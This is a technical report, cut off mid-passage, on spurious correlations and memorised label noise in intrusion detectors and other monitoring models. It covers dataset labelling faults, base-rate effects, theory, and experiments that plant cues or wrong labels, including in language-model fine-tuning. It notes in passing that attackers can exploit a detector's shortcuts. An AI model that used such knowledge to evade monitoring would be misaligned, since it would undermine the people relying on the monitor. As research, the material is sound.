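# Spurious correlations and memorised noise in large monitoring models, and the security risks they create

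## Background: what a monitoring model learns from operational data

A monitoring model is trained to read a stream of records and flag those that suggest an attack, a fault or another event of interest. Hospitals run such models on patients' vital signs, factories on vibration readings, software firms on server logs and security teams on network traffic. The models usually learn from operational data, which are the records a working system produces in normal use, or from laboratory imitations of those records. The data contain chance patterns, wrong labels and traces of how people gathered them. A model can fit any of these instead of whatever causes the attack or fault, and still score very well in testing. It then fails when the pattern stops holding, and an attacker who discovers the pattern can make that happen on purpose.

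An intrusion detector, a program that watches a network for unauthorised use, can read traffic as flows. A flow is a one-line summary of the packets that two machines exchange within a set period using the same source and destination addresses, port numbers and transport protocol. It records measurements, called features, such as the duration, the number of packets, the bytes sent and the pauses between packets. CICIDS2017, a widely used public dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains over 2.8 million flows with about 80 features each.

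Every training flow also carries a label, either "benign" or the name of an attack. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) writes the learning problem as Y = f(X) + ε, where Y is the label, X is the features and ε is the part of the label that the features cannot explain. Training looks for an f that reproduces the labels, but the equation does not require f to be related to how attacks work.

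### Where the labels come from

Traffic is unlabelled when it is collected, so someone has to label it. In injection timing, one of the most successful methods in the survey by Guerra and colleagues, researchers run a closed network, start and stop an attack at known times, and label the traffic in between as malicious. Others write scripts that imitate office workers and label everything the scripts send as normal. Some set up honeypots, decoy machines whose monitored services only an intruder should have reason to contact, and label all the traffic that reaches them as malicious. In the DARPA recordings of 1998 and 1999, which simulated a small air force base, traffic from outside the network was labelled malicious and traffic from inside normal.

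These methods label a flow by its circumstances, such as when it happened, where it came from or which program sent it, so the label may not match the flow's content. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found that CICIDS2017's labels were based only on the two addresses and the time window. Most of the dataset's attacks need to send data over an open connection, yet many of the flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet recordings, two thirds of the infected machines' attempts to reach their controller were refused, but the dataset still included them as botnet traffic. When the team moved such empty flows into a separate "attempted" category, botnet flows fell from 2,208 to 738 and web brute-force flows from 1,365 to 151. Including its fixes to the way the software divided traffic into flows, the team rebuilt or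 relabelled more than 20 percent of the traces.

The label "benign" also has a weakness, because it is usually assigned by default. The labelling tool in *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) marks a flow as benign if it does not appear on the list of known attacks. This is fairly safe in a laboratory, where the people who wrote the list also launched the attacks. It is not safe in the company's own traffic, where an undetected intrusion would enter the training data as an example of normal behaviour. For this reason, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, prefer to call real traffic "background" rather than claim it is harmless.

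CICIDS2017 is not the only dataset with faults. In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues manually checked 67 attack classes across five popular datasets. They found mislabelled data in 20 classes and side effects of the simulation in 17, and only 10 classes had none of the faults they looked for. Corrected versions can still need more cleaning. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from an improved release of CICIDS2017 but still had to drop 384,774 of 2,099,971 flows, because they were exact duplicates or because identical measurements appeared under more than one label.

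The company could instead train on decisions made by analysts in its security operations centre, the team that reads alerts and decides which to pursue. *REFINE* (2026), a system for sorting alerts, uses analysts' choices to escalate or dismiss as its labels, and the paper acknowledges that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes analysts who closed tickets as benign because the suspicious traffic had already been dropped. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned practitioners about false alarms and found that most were true alarms with a legitimate explanation. So "benign" on a ticket may mean that nothing happened, that a defence worked, or that the analyst knew who was responsible. A model trained on tickets learns the team's habits of judgement as well as whatever it learns about attacks.

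### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that does not come from the thing the label names. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, gives the statistical half of this in symbols. An attribute A is linked to a label Y in the training data if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. On its own the inequality is too generous, since a feature that really does betray an attack satisfies it as well. The causal half has to come from outside the formula.

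A cue is a feature that is spuriously correlated with the label. A core feature is one that the mechanism of the attack or fault ties to the label. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue and works only while the cue stays correlated with the label. *UNMASK* distinguishes the cues present in the data from the usually smaller set that a given model relies on. Finding a cue in a dataset therefore does not show that any model used it.

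Spurious correlations have three sources. One is coincidence. Suppose the company has recorded ten attacks and keeps a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. The chance that a given feature is "yes" in all ten attacks is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one of the thousand will be. Attacks are then twice as common among flows where that feature is "yes" as in the traffic overall, purely by chance.

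Another source is a hidden common cause. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a car's turn indicator and steering wheel, which move together. Someone who didn't know about drivers might conclude that one moves the other. Similarly, if intruders on the company's network prefer weekends, when fewer staff are on duty, and the large backups also run then, backup traffic will predict attacks. If the detector doesn't see the day of the week, its input contains nothing that explains the correlation.

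The remaining source is the collection artefact, a cue created by the way people gathered, labelled or merged the data. If every attack in the training set came from one laboratory machine on a Friday afternoon, that machine's address and Friday's timestamps identify the attacks perfectly. Real detectors have learned such cues. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) warns of the same problem in medicine, where instruments and devices accompany certain procedures or stages of disease. Selecting records can also create an artefact without adding anything to them. One experimental set-up in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) produces a misleading pattern purely through the choice of which texts to keep.

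Many artefacts could also be classed as hidden common causes, since the tester's schedule determines both the timestamp and the label. A separate name is still useful because the tester's schedule doesn't affect the company's own traffic, whereas weekends will keep bringing both backups and intruders for a while after the company switches its detector on.

A feature is a core feature if changing it alone would make the event more or less likely, and a cue if it would not. An attacking machine's address is a cue, because the attack is just as likely from a new address. A weekend backup is also a cue, because intruders would still come if it were cancelled. In a slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a web server by sending it fragments of requests at long intervals, the timing is a core feature, because shortening the intervals would free the server.

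The test has to be reversed for symptoms. A worn bearing makes a machine vibrate, so vibration is worth monitoring even though damping it won't mend the bearing. For a symptom, the test is whether the feature would have been different if the event had not happened, all else being equal. Vibration passes, because the machine would have vibrated less without the wear. The laboratory machine's address fails both versions of the test, because the machine keeps its address whether or not it attacks anyone. Applying either version requires an intervention or knowledge of how the records were produced, since the correlation alone is not enough.

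### Memorised noise

Noise is variation in inputs or labels that carries no information about new cases. A model memorises a training example when it fits that example using details peculiar to it. Suppose a clerk mislabels a harmless network flow as an attack, and the flow lasted 1.08 seconds and carried 4,217 bytes. A model with enough capacity can reproduce the wrong label by associating that exact combination of numbers with an attack.

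A spurious correlation, by contrast, is a pattern that many examples share. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) separates the two using artificial data in which each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and its own set of random numbers. Deleting examples also separates them. If the clerk's flow were removed from the training set, nothing would lead the model to classify it as an attack, but the shortcut would survive the removal of any one of the thousands of flows from the laboratory machine. There is some evidence that the difference also exists inside trained networks. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), researchers took a network that had memorised noise in an arithmetic task and restored its internal activations from before it memorised the noise. The network then recalled far less of the noise but lost little of its general skill.

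Shortcuts and memorisation also interact. The minority of examples that contradict a shortcut, such as harmless flows from the laboratory machine, usually correct it, because the model must find a better rule to get them right. But in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, a model that could memorise these exceptions one by one kept the shortcut and generalised badly.

A high test score can hide both problems if the test set comes from the same recordings as the training set. The usual practice is to shuffle all the flows and set some aside for testing. Engelen and colleagues set aside a quarter. But an attack tool may produce thousands of nearly identical flows in one session, and shuffling puts some of them in each set. The laboratory machine's address then predicts the label as well in testing as it did in training. Memorised details also raise the score, because the test set contains copies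 or near-copies of the flows that the model memorised. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites published figures on duplication and overlap between training and test data for three common datasets, including CICIDS2017.

A session-disjoint split, in which no recording session contributes to both the training and test data, removes this advantage. It doesn't help with a cue that runs through every session, such as the same attacking machine appearing in all of them. Detecting such a cue requires test data that differ from the training data in the way that the company's real traffic will. Such a difference is called distribution shift.

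### Rare attacks and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real events that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real events. Analysts notice precision most because it determines how often an alert is worth their time.

Suppose the company's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. The detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

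| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

Precision is 9 divided by about 1,009, or 0.9 percent, so more than 99 in 100 alerts are false. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false ones, a false-positive rate of about one in 111,000. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, calling the problem the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

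The difficulty is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. About a fifth of the flows in the original CICIDS2017 are labelled as attacks. On a million flows with that mixture, the same detector would have a precision above 99 percent.

Ten attacks a day is, if anything, too high an estimate. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a commercial operations centre that monitors between 1 and 10 million connections a day. At two of the centre's clients, detection rules raised about 30 million alerts in 390 days, and the centre reported 42 incidents. These figures show how rare real incidents are, but they don't give a false-positive rate for a trained model, because the rules are hand-written and the centre counts an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. When incidents are this rare, a shortcut that seldom fails can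 still produce far more false alerts than real ones. If one in a thousand harmless events happens to share the cue, a million such events a day will give analysts a thousand extra alerts.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor detection of rare attacks. Engelen and colleagues trained a classifier on CICIDS2017 before and after their corrections, and its overall accuracy was 0.99 every time. Yet it caught only 45 percent of the botnet flows on the original data and 99 percent after the corrections. This improvement didn't change the overall figure because botnet flows were less than a thousandth of the total.

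### What counts as large

That classifier was a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, and it was small by current standards. In this report, a "large" model is an overparameterised network, one with enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Some are pre-trained traffic models, which learn first from many unlabelled packets and then from a smaller labelled set. Others are large language models that read logs or alerts as text, like the alert-sorting agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). Size matters because a network this large can store both a general rule and a long list of exceptions.

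A result from a random forest applies only partly to large monitoring models. If it exposes a cue in a dataset, that cue is available to any model trained on the same data, but only tests on the large model can show whether it relies on the cue. A language model may never have trained on the company's flows, in which case its shortcuts would have to come from its earlier training or from the wording of the alert.

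Several kinds of evidence bear on the problem. Mathematical results show what a model must do under stated assumptions, which operational data may not meet. Researchers who plant a cue or a wrong label know the right answer and can measure how the model responds, though a planted cue may be cruder than a natural one. Re-tests of published detectors, on corrected data or with a suspect feature scrambled, can show that a particular system relied on a natural cue. Literature surveys give some idea of how many studies share the fault. Demonstrated attacks establish that an adversary could exploit a cue. Records from deployed systems are the only direct evidence of failure in real use, but they seldom isolate the cause. Trials of remedies measure how much of a known dependence a fix removes on the trial data.

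## Theory: why large models fit chance patterns and collection artefacts

### How strong a coincidence can get

Coincidences such as the coin-toss feature that matched all ten attacks grow stronger with more features and weaker with more examples. If m features have nothing to do with the label and the data contain n independent examples, the largest correlation between any feature and the label is roughly

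√(2 ln m / n),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the correlation, ignoring its sign, runs from 0 to 1. With 10,000 features and 100 examples this comes to about 0.4, which could easily pass for a discovery. With 10,000 examples it is about 0.04.

The correlation of one irrelevant feature with the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the most extreme of m draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from the centre. Multiplying the two gives the formula. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of m, a hundred times as many features raises the largest correlation only from 0.4 to about 0.5, whereas a hundred times as many examples divides it by ten. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the full distribution, which replaces 2 ln m with 2 ln m − ln ln m and lowers the first figure from 0.43 to 0.40. *Efficient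 Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out that the largest correlation can get close to 1 if the number of examples stays fixed while features keep accumulating.

A model that combines irrelevant features can match the label more closely than any one of them does. Fan and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method kept 25 of the measurements, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's real activity. That figure has to be compared with what the best 25 of 47,292 irrelevant measurements could achieve on 90 people. By the formula, the best single one would typically reach about 0.46. A network that builds its own features from raw packets has no fixed m, but it can form many more combinations than a table of 80 columns contains.

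The calculation needs measurements whose extreme values are very rare. In network traffic, a few enormous transfers dwarf the rest in byte count and duration, so the formula is only a guide to the size of the effect. The calculation also needs independent examples, and this requirement is a much bigger problem.

### When a million records count as a hundred

Flows from one recording session share a machine, a tool, a network configuration and an afternoon. The thousandth flow from a session therefore adds little to the first 999. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several members of each household, and they correct for it with a formula that applies here too. If each session contributes k records, and records from the same session have a correlation of r with one another, then n records are worth only

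n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones.

If the company has 1,000,000 flows from 50 sessions of 20,000 flows each, and r is 0.5, the divisor is about 10,000, so the million flows are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The table shows how this number depends on r, and how strong a coincidence to expect among 10,000 irrelevant features.

| Correlation within a session (r) | Effective number of flows | Largest chance correlation |
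|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | about 5,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.6 |

Even an r of 0.01, which few people would notice in the data, makes the effective sample 99.5 percent smaller than the apparent one. Longer recordings don't help much, because the effective number approaches the number of sessions divided by r as k grows. With r at 0.5, the company could record ten times as many flows in each of its 50 sessions and still have an effective number of about 100.

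The formula strictly applies to estimating an average. For a correlation between a feature and a label, r should be the product of two numbers, one measuring how alike the feature's values are within a session and the other how alike the labels are. If each session contains only attacks or only ordinary traffic, the labels within it are identical, so the second number is 1 and the table applies with the feature's own r. If every session had the same mixture of attacks and ordinary traffic, the second number would be close to zero, and the million flows would be worth almost a million independent observations. Mixing the traffic within sessions therefore helps more than recording for longer.

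New sessions weaken chance correlations, because a feature that matched the label by luck in the first 50 sessions would match it in the next 50 only by luck. They do not weaken correlations produced by hidden common causes or collection artefacts if the cause is still present. If intrusions and backups both tend to happen at weekends, another year of records will still show that backups predict attacks. If testers launch every attack from the same laboratory machine, another thousand sessions will only make the machine's address look like a more reliable sign of an attack. The new sessions have to break the link, for example by using different machines.

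### Why training can favour the cue

A dataset with a strong spurious cue usually contains core features as well, and a large network could learn either. Whichever feature an overparameterised model uses, it can memorise the examples that the feature fails to predict. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples.

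Suppose a training set has 1,000 flows, half of them attacks. Classifying them by the laboratory machine's address gets 100 wrong, which are either harmless flows from that machine or attacks from elsewhere. Packet timing is a core feature, but the measurements are noisy, so classifying by timing gets 150 wrong, spread evenly over the data. A model that uses the address has to memorise only 100 flows, compared with 150 for one that uses timing, so training favours the address. After memorising these flows, both models score 100 percent on the training data. The comparison below assumes that memorised flows don't help with new ones.

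| | Address (cue) | Timing (core feature) |
|---|---|---|
| Flows to memorise | 100 | 150 |
| Accuracy on new flows from the same source | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy if the address matches the label only half the time | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy on flows that contradict the cue | 0% | 85% |

An ordinary test set would also favour the address, by five points.

Two properties of the data determine whether larger models do better or worse than smaller ones in their worst group. The majority fraction is the share of training examples on which the cue agrees with the label. The spurious-core information ratio is the variance of the core feature's noise divided by the variance of the cue's noise, so a high ratio means that the cue is the cleaner signal. In simulations with 3,000 examples, a majority fraction of 0.9 and a ratio of 100, Sagawa and colleagues found that the best small models got 28.5 percent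 wrong in their worst group, while very large ones got about 55 percent wrong. When they balanced the groups, or made the cue noisy enough, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

They also proved a version of the claim for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. When such a classifier can fit the data perfectly, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves towards the fit with the smallest weights. In the proof, every example has a core feature, a cue and its own long list of random numbers. Long random lists are almost perpendicular to one another, so putting weight on one example's list corrects the prediction for that example and hardly affects any other. Each example memorised adds a similar amount to the squared weights. The total therefore grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier uses the cue, and with the size of the whole training set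 if it uses a noisy core feature. If the exceptions are rare enough, using the cue requires smaller weights. With at most one exception in 2,001 examples and an almost noiseless cue, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of some group wrong. Exceptions could easily be that rare in a capture where nearly every attack comes from one machine.

The experiments behind the theory date from 2020 and used small image classifiers. One classified celebrities' hair as blond or not, where hair colour was correlated with gender, and the other classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, where most waterbirds appeared against water. Sagawa and colleagues applied a standard remedy, giving extra weight during training to rare combinations such as waterbirds on land, and varied the size of the model. On the celebrity photographs, error in the worst-performing group was 25.6 percent for the smallest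 network and over 60 percent for large ones, even though average error improved. On the bird photographs, it was 26.6 percent for the best small model and at least 42.4 percent for models large enough to fit all the training data.

The experiments show that giving some examples extra weight can stop working as a model gets larger. The proof explains why: a linear model that fits every example perfectly ends up with the same solution whether or not some examples carry extra weight. The experiments do not show that enlarging an ordinarily trained model makes its shortcuts worse. Without the extra weight, error in the worst group was high at every size, above 50 percent on the celebrity photographs and about 44 percent on the birds.

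### When exceptions correct the model

Which feature a model learns first depends on the scale of each feature's values as well as on how many examples each feature would leave to memorise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* describes a case in which a model learns a spurious cue first, even though the core feature always agrees with the label and would leave nothing to memorise. The cue agrees with the label in only 90 percent of the training examples, but its values are scaled up fivefold, and gradient descent picks up larger signals faster. The rest of training depends on whether the examples also carry random details of their own.

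Without such details, the model soon classifies nearly all of the majority correctly, and most of the remaining error comes from the exceptions. Because the model can't fit the exceptions one at a time, further training can reduce the error only by shifting weight to the core feature. The model eventually classifies new examples of both kinds correctly.

When the random details are added, training still starts with the cue, but the model can now fit each exception using that exception's own details. Its training error falls to zero while it still relies on the cue, so nothing remains to push it towards the core feature. In the test data the cue agrees with the label only half the time, so the model does no better than guessing. The accompanying theorem covers linear models as the number of examples grows without limit. It requires enough random details to keep the examples distinct and a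 cue strong enough for training to learn it faster than those details.

Network records resemble the case with random details, because exact measurements often identify a single flow and raw packets contain even more identifying detail. This suggests that a few harmless flows from the laboratory machine may not be enough to stop a large detector from relying on the address. A small model with rounded inputs might learn more from the same flows.

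The core feature lost here because its signal was small, whereas in the example of the 1,000 flows it lost because it was noisy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the spurious cue is less noisy than the core feature, and that a core feature could also lose because it is more complicated. Many attacks are complicated to recognise. A slow denial-of-service attack, for example, shows only in the relation between many packets, whereas an address is a single field.

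### Features with no link to the label

A model can also memorise a feature that is useless even in the training data. For instance, the source port of an outgoing connection is often close to random, but a detector that has memorised the port used in one training attack might flag a new harmless flow that happens to use the same port. Bombari and Mondelli (2024) quantify this effect in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*. They split each training example into a core part, which determines the label, and an irrelevant part. After training, they keep the irrelevant part, replace the core part with an unrelated one, and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label. If it does, the model must have memorised the irrelevant part, since nothing else in the input is connected with that label.

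The effect is the product of two terms. One is the model's stability, meaning how much its output on an example changes when that example joins the training set. An example that the model would have got right anyway changes little, so there is little to memorise. The other is feature alignment, which measures how similar the original and the altered example look to the model once it has discounted everything that the other training examples explain. Together they give an upper bound on the covariance between the output and the original label:

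covariance ≤ γ × √R × √Var(g),

where γ is the typical alignment, R is the model's average squared error on new data and Var(g) is the variance of the labels.

In the models analysed, γ is above zero whenever the irrelevant part takes up a fixed share of the input, and it rises with that share. It also depends on the activation function, the curve each artificial neuron applies to its input. If half the input is irrelevant, one activation function in the experiments gives a γ of 1/4 and another gives 1/256. In tests on images with a border of random noise, the networks could often recover the right label from the border alone, but less often as the number of training images grew and ordinary accuracy improved. Memorisation is therefore less of a concern for common attacks, which a detector can learn from many examples. Rare attacks have the highest error, so they leave the most room for it.

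Bombari and Mondelli (2025) then studied cues that do correlate with the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses linear models trained in the ordinary way. With more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, the model does not rely on the cue on average. Engineers usually add a penalty to reduce the error from noisy labels, but it also moves some weight from the core feature to the cue. The paper proves that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance on the cue is still increasing. An engineer who tunes a detector for the best score on data from the same source will therefore tend to choose a setting with some reliance on the cue, even if the model memorises no exceptions. In this analysis, extra parameters act like an additional penalty, so the argument also applies to larger models.

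Relying on the cue causes errors when the cue and the core feature no longer occur together. If outputs and labels both have variance 1, and the covariance between the label and the cue-driven output is 0.6, the squared error on such data is at least 0.4.

### When memorising helps

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that accuracy can depend on memorisation. Many kinds of data consist of a few common types and a long tail of rare ones, and a training set will contain some rare types exactly once. Fitting such an example improves accuracy on new cases if its type makes up about one in n of all cases, where n is the size of the training set, but gains almost nothing if the type is far rarer. A single example is not enough to tell how rare its type is, so the best policy is to fit them all, including the ones that turn out to be useless.

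Feldman's definition of memorisation compares two training runs:

memorisation = Pr(model gives label y to x, trained with the example) − Pr(model gives label y to x, trained without it).

A large difference, such as 0.5 or more, means the model gets the example right only because it was trained on it. This definition covers more than examples the model fits through their peculiar details, because an example that meets it can still help the model with later cases of the same type.

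The main theorem quantifies how much error is added by each example that appears only once and that the model fails to fit. For a typical long-tailed distribution with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their type. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is around 15 percent when there are ten classes. Feldman also cites experiments with a training method that protects privacy by limiting the influence of any one record. A model trained this way reached 82.7 percent accuracy on photographs of house numbers, while the same model reached 92.8 percent without the protection.

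Rare attacks fit this description. If the company has recorded a technique only once, a detector that does not learn from single examples will miss it the next time. But the detector cannot distinguish that record from a mislabelled one. Feldman's argument implies that it should fit the odd record anyway, provided that the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. Memorising a wrong label can do harm when there are many similar, correctly labelled flows from which the detector could learn the right one. The theory is less useful for errors that occur in bulk, such as the refused connections labelled as botnet traffic in CICIDS2017. A model would learn those as a rule, much as it learns a genuine type of attack.

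The benefit of memorisation depends on what Feldman calls coupling: the model's prediction on one example of a type must carry over to others of that type. A detector that memorises a rare attack's sequence of commands may catch the next attack of that type, but memorising the timestamp only helps it fit the original example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can also combine rare features they have memorised separately. This could help detect intrusions that use known but unusual techniques in a new order.

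Memorising wrong labels can also be harmless, which researchers call benign overfitting. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* demonstrates it with a curve fitted to noisy points. When each point carries a small amount of random detail, the fitted model follows the true curve except for narrow spikes at the training points, where it reproduces the noise. New points fall between the spikes, so the model predicts them well. With ten times as much random detail, the model relies mostly on that detail to fit the points and only partly learns the curve. With no random detail, it has to bend the whole curve to pass through every noisy point, and it generalises worst.

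Removing details that identify individual examples stopped the model from failing when the labels were correct and a cue was present, but made it fail when the labels were noisy, at least if it was trained until it fitted every point. Operational data contain both cues and wrong labels, so the theory does not settle in general whether such details should be removed.

A model that can correct its answer on one example without changing the others can memorise a clerk's mistake harmlessly. The same ability can do damage when the example is an exception to a shortcut, because the model can memorise the exception and keep using the shortcut when it should have learned a different rule. Results on benign overfitting offer little reassurance about a detector that moves to another network, because they usually concern average error on data from the same source, where the shortcut still works.

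### What carries over to large pre-trained models

The calculations about coincidence and effective sample size depend more on the data than on the model, so they apply to any detector trained on labelled records. The results about cues and memorisation are less certain to apply to large pre-trained networks. The proofs by Sagawa and colleagues, by Bombari and Mondelli, and in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* concern models that adjust weights on a fixed set of features, but further training usually changes the features that a pre-trained network has learned. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* leaves large language models to future work. Feldman considers coupling likely in deep networks but does not prove it, and a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

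Pre-training also changes where learning starts. In the linear models that Bombari and Mondelli studied, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting point. If something similar holds for a pre-trained traffic model, the outcome depends on what the model learned from unlabelled packets. Pre-training that made timing patterns easy to read could make the core feature easier to learn than the shortcut, but if it mostly taught the model to recognise addresses, the shortcut would become even easier to learn. The theory does not establish which case is more common.

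Most of these arguments also assume that training continues until the model fits every example. Engineers often stop earlier, and a language model adapted with one pass over the company's records may never memorise the exceptions. But failing to memorise them would not by itself make the model use the core feature. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a strong penalty kept large models from fitting every example. With this penalty, worst-group error fell when the rare groups were given extra weight, but stayed the same or rose under ordinary training.

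A language model that reads the company's alerts without further training has not fitted any of the company's labels, so the theory applies only to its original training data. The company usually cannot inspect that data.

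## Controlled experiments with planted noise and planted cues

Experimenters who plant a false pattern can measure directly how much a model relies on it. The cleanest method is to train two models on the same data, adding the planted cue for only one of them. The experimenters then test both models on examples where the cue agrees with the label and on examples where it contradicts the label.

Suppose a team adds an unusual but harmless header value to most of the attack flows in a training set. A model trained on the altered flows gets 98 percent right when the value agrees with the label and 60 percent when it doesn't. A second model, trained on the original flows, gets 94 and 93 percent on the same tests. The gap is 38 points for the first model and 1 point for the second, so the planted value accounts for about 37 points of the first model's gap. Without the second model, the team could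 not rule out that the examples where the value and label disagree were harder to classify.

Planted wrong labels allow a similar measurement. Because the experimenter keeps a copy of the true labels, they can count how many wrong labels the model has memorised and separately measure how well it has learned the real rule.

### Fitting random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. This left no real rule to learn, yet a network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set. On the test set it scored 9.78 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100 percent in training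 but scored 85.75 percent in testing, so training accuracy could not distinguish the useful model from the useless one.

On ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20 percent of about a million random labels with its training settings unchanged. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to do so sooner than with real photographs given random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest random images are easier to memorise because they differ more from one another. If so, raw packets full of identifying detail should be easy to memorise too.

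When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned what remained of the true pattern and memorised the random labels. A penalty on large weights stopped one architecture from fitting random labels, but others still fitted them perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d features. For a million flows with 80 features each, that is 2,000,080 parameters, which is very small by current standards. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments suggest that training often finds them.

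*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results troubled theorists. The classical explanation for good test performance is that a model can represent only fairly simple rules, which keeps training error close to test error. Random labels force test error to be high, so a model limited to simple rules should also have had high training error. The large networks had almost none, so an inability to memorise false labels cannot be why they work on true ones.

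### Whether the rule or the noise comes first

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used arithmetic to study how a network holds a true rule and wrong labels at the same time. They trained networks on addition that wraps round at 113, much as hours wrap round at 12, using half of the 12,769 possible sums, some with wrong answers. With 80 percent of the training answers wrong, the networks did badly on new sums, but they had still learned the rule. Each neuron's weights contained a regular wave, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the networks answered new sums almost perfectly. The part they removed held most of the memorised noise.

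This filter works because mathematicians know what a solution to this kind of sum looks like. Liu and Lu also tried a general method that sorts neurons into useful and memorising ones, but it recovered much less of the rule. A security team has no formula for attacks, so it could not apply the filter to a detector.

The networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. In *Reason to Rote*, language models did the opposite. By step 4,000 of training, they gave the right answer to nearly every mislabelled sum, and they memorised the wrong answers only afterwards. The order matters because engineers often stop training early, hoping the model will learn the rule but not the noise, and this works if the model learns the rule first.

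Liu and Lu suggest that their result comes from using the whole training set for every weight update, which lets each wrong label influence the weights more than a correct one does. They found the same order on images of handwritten digits. Engineers usually train language models on small batches, so the order in *Reason to Rote* may be closer to what happens in practice. But the two studies also used different architectures and tasks, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

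### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

A company that adapts a language model to its own tickets normally fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers corrupted 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training answers for three models, then tested the models on clean data. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive or negative and answering questions about a passage.

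| Model | Parameters | Reviews, clean labels | Reviews, 40% wrong | Questions, clean answers | Questions, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3 | 75.5 | 35.5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 57.7 | 68.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 73.9 |

The review scores are percentages of correct answers, and the question scores measure overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100. With 20 percent of the review labels flipped, no model lost more than four points. Accuracy fell quickly with more flipped labels, and at 40 percent Qwen2 did little better than chance. Typing errors in the input texts usually changed the scores by about two points or less, and sometimes improved them.

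Individual figures need some caution because chance differences between training runs may be large. Llama-2 scored slightly higher with 30 percent of the review labels flipped than with none. On the questions, it scored 52.2 with 30 percent of the answers wrong but 73.9 with 40 percent wrong, and the extra wrong answers are unlikely to have helped. Test scores also don't measure how many of the wrong labels a model memorised.

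Engineers often fine-tune large models by training a small set of added weights and freezing the rest. The researchers cite earlier work in which this made models more resistant to wrong labels, supposedly because the added weights can memorise less. They found no such benefit when they tested GPT-2. With 40 percent of the review labels flipped, it scored 73.9 percent with added weights and 75.5 percent with full training.

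### Sentence structure as a cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a cue in sentence grammar. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the link between Paris and France, and sorted them by relation, such as country, birthplace or genre. They gave each relation its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The sentences stated only that two things were related, so the wording did not reveal which relation it was. The team fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 of these examples. They then asked the models for the same kinds of facts in the usual pattern and in another relation's pattern.

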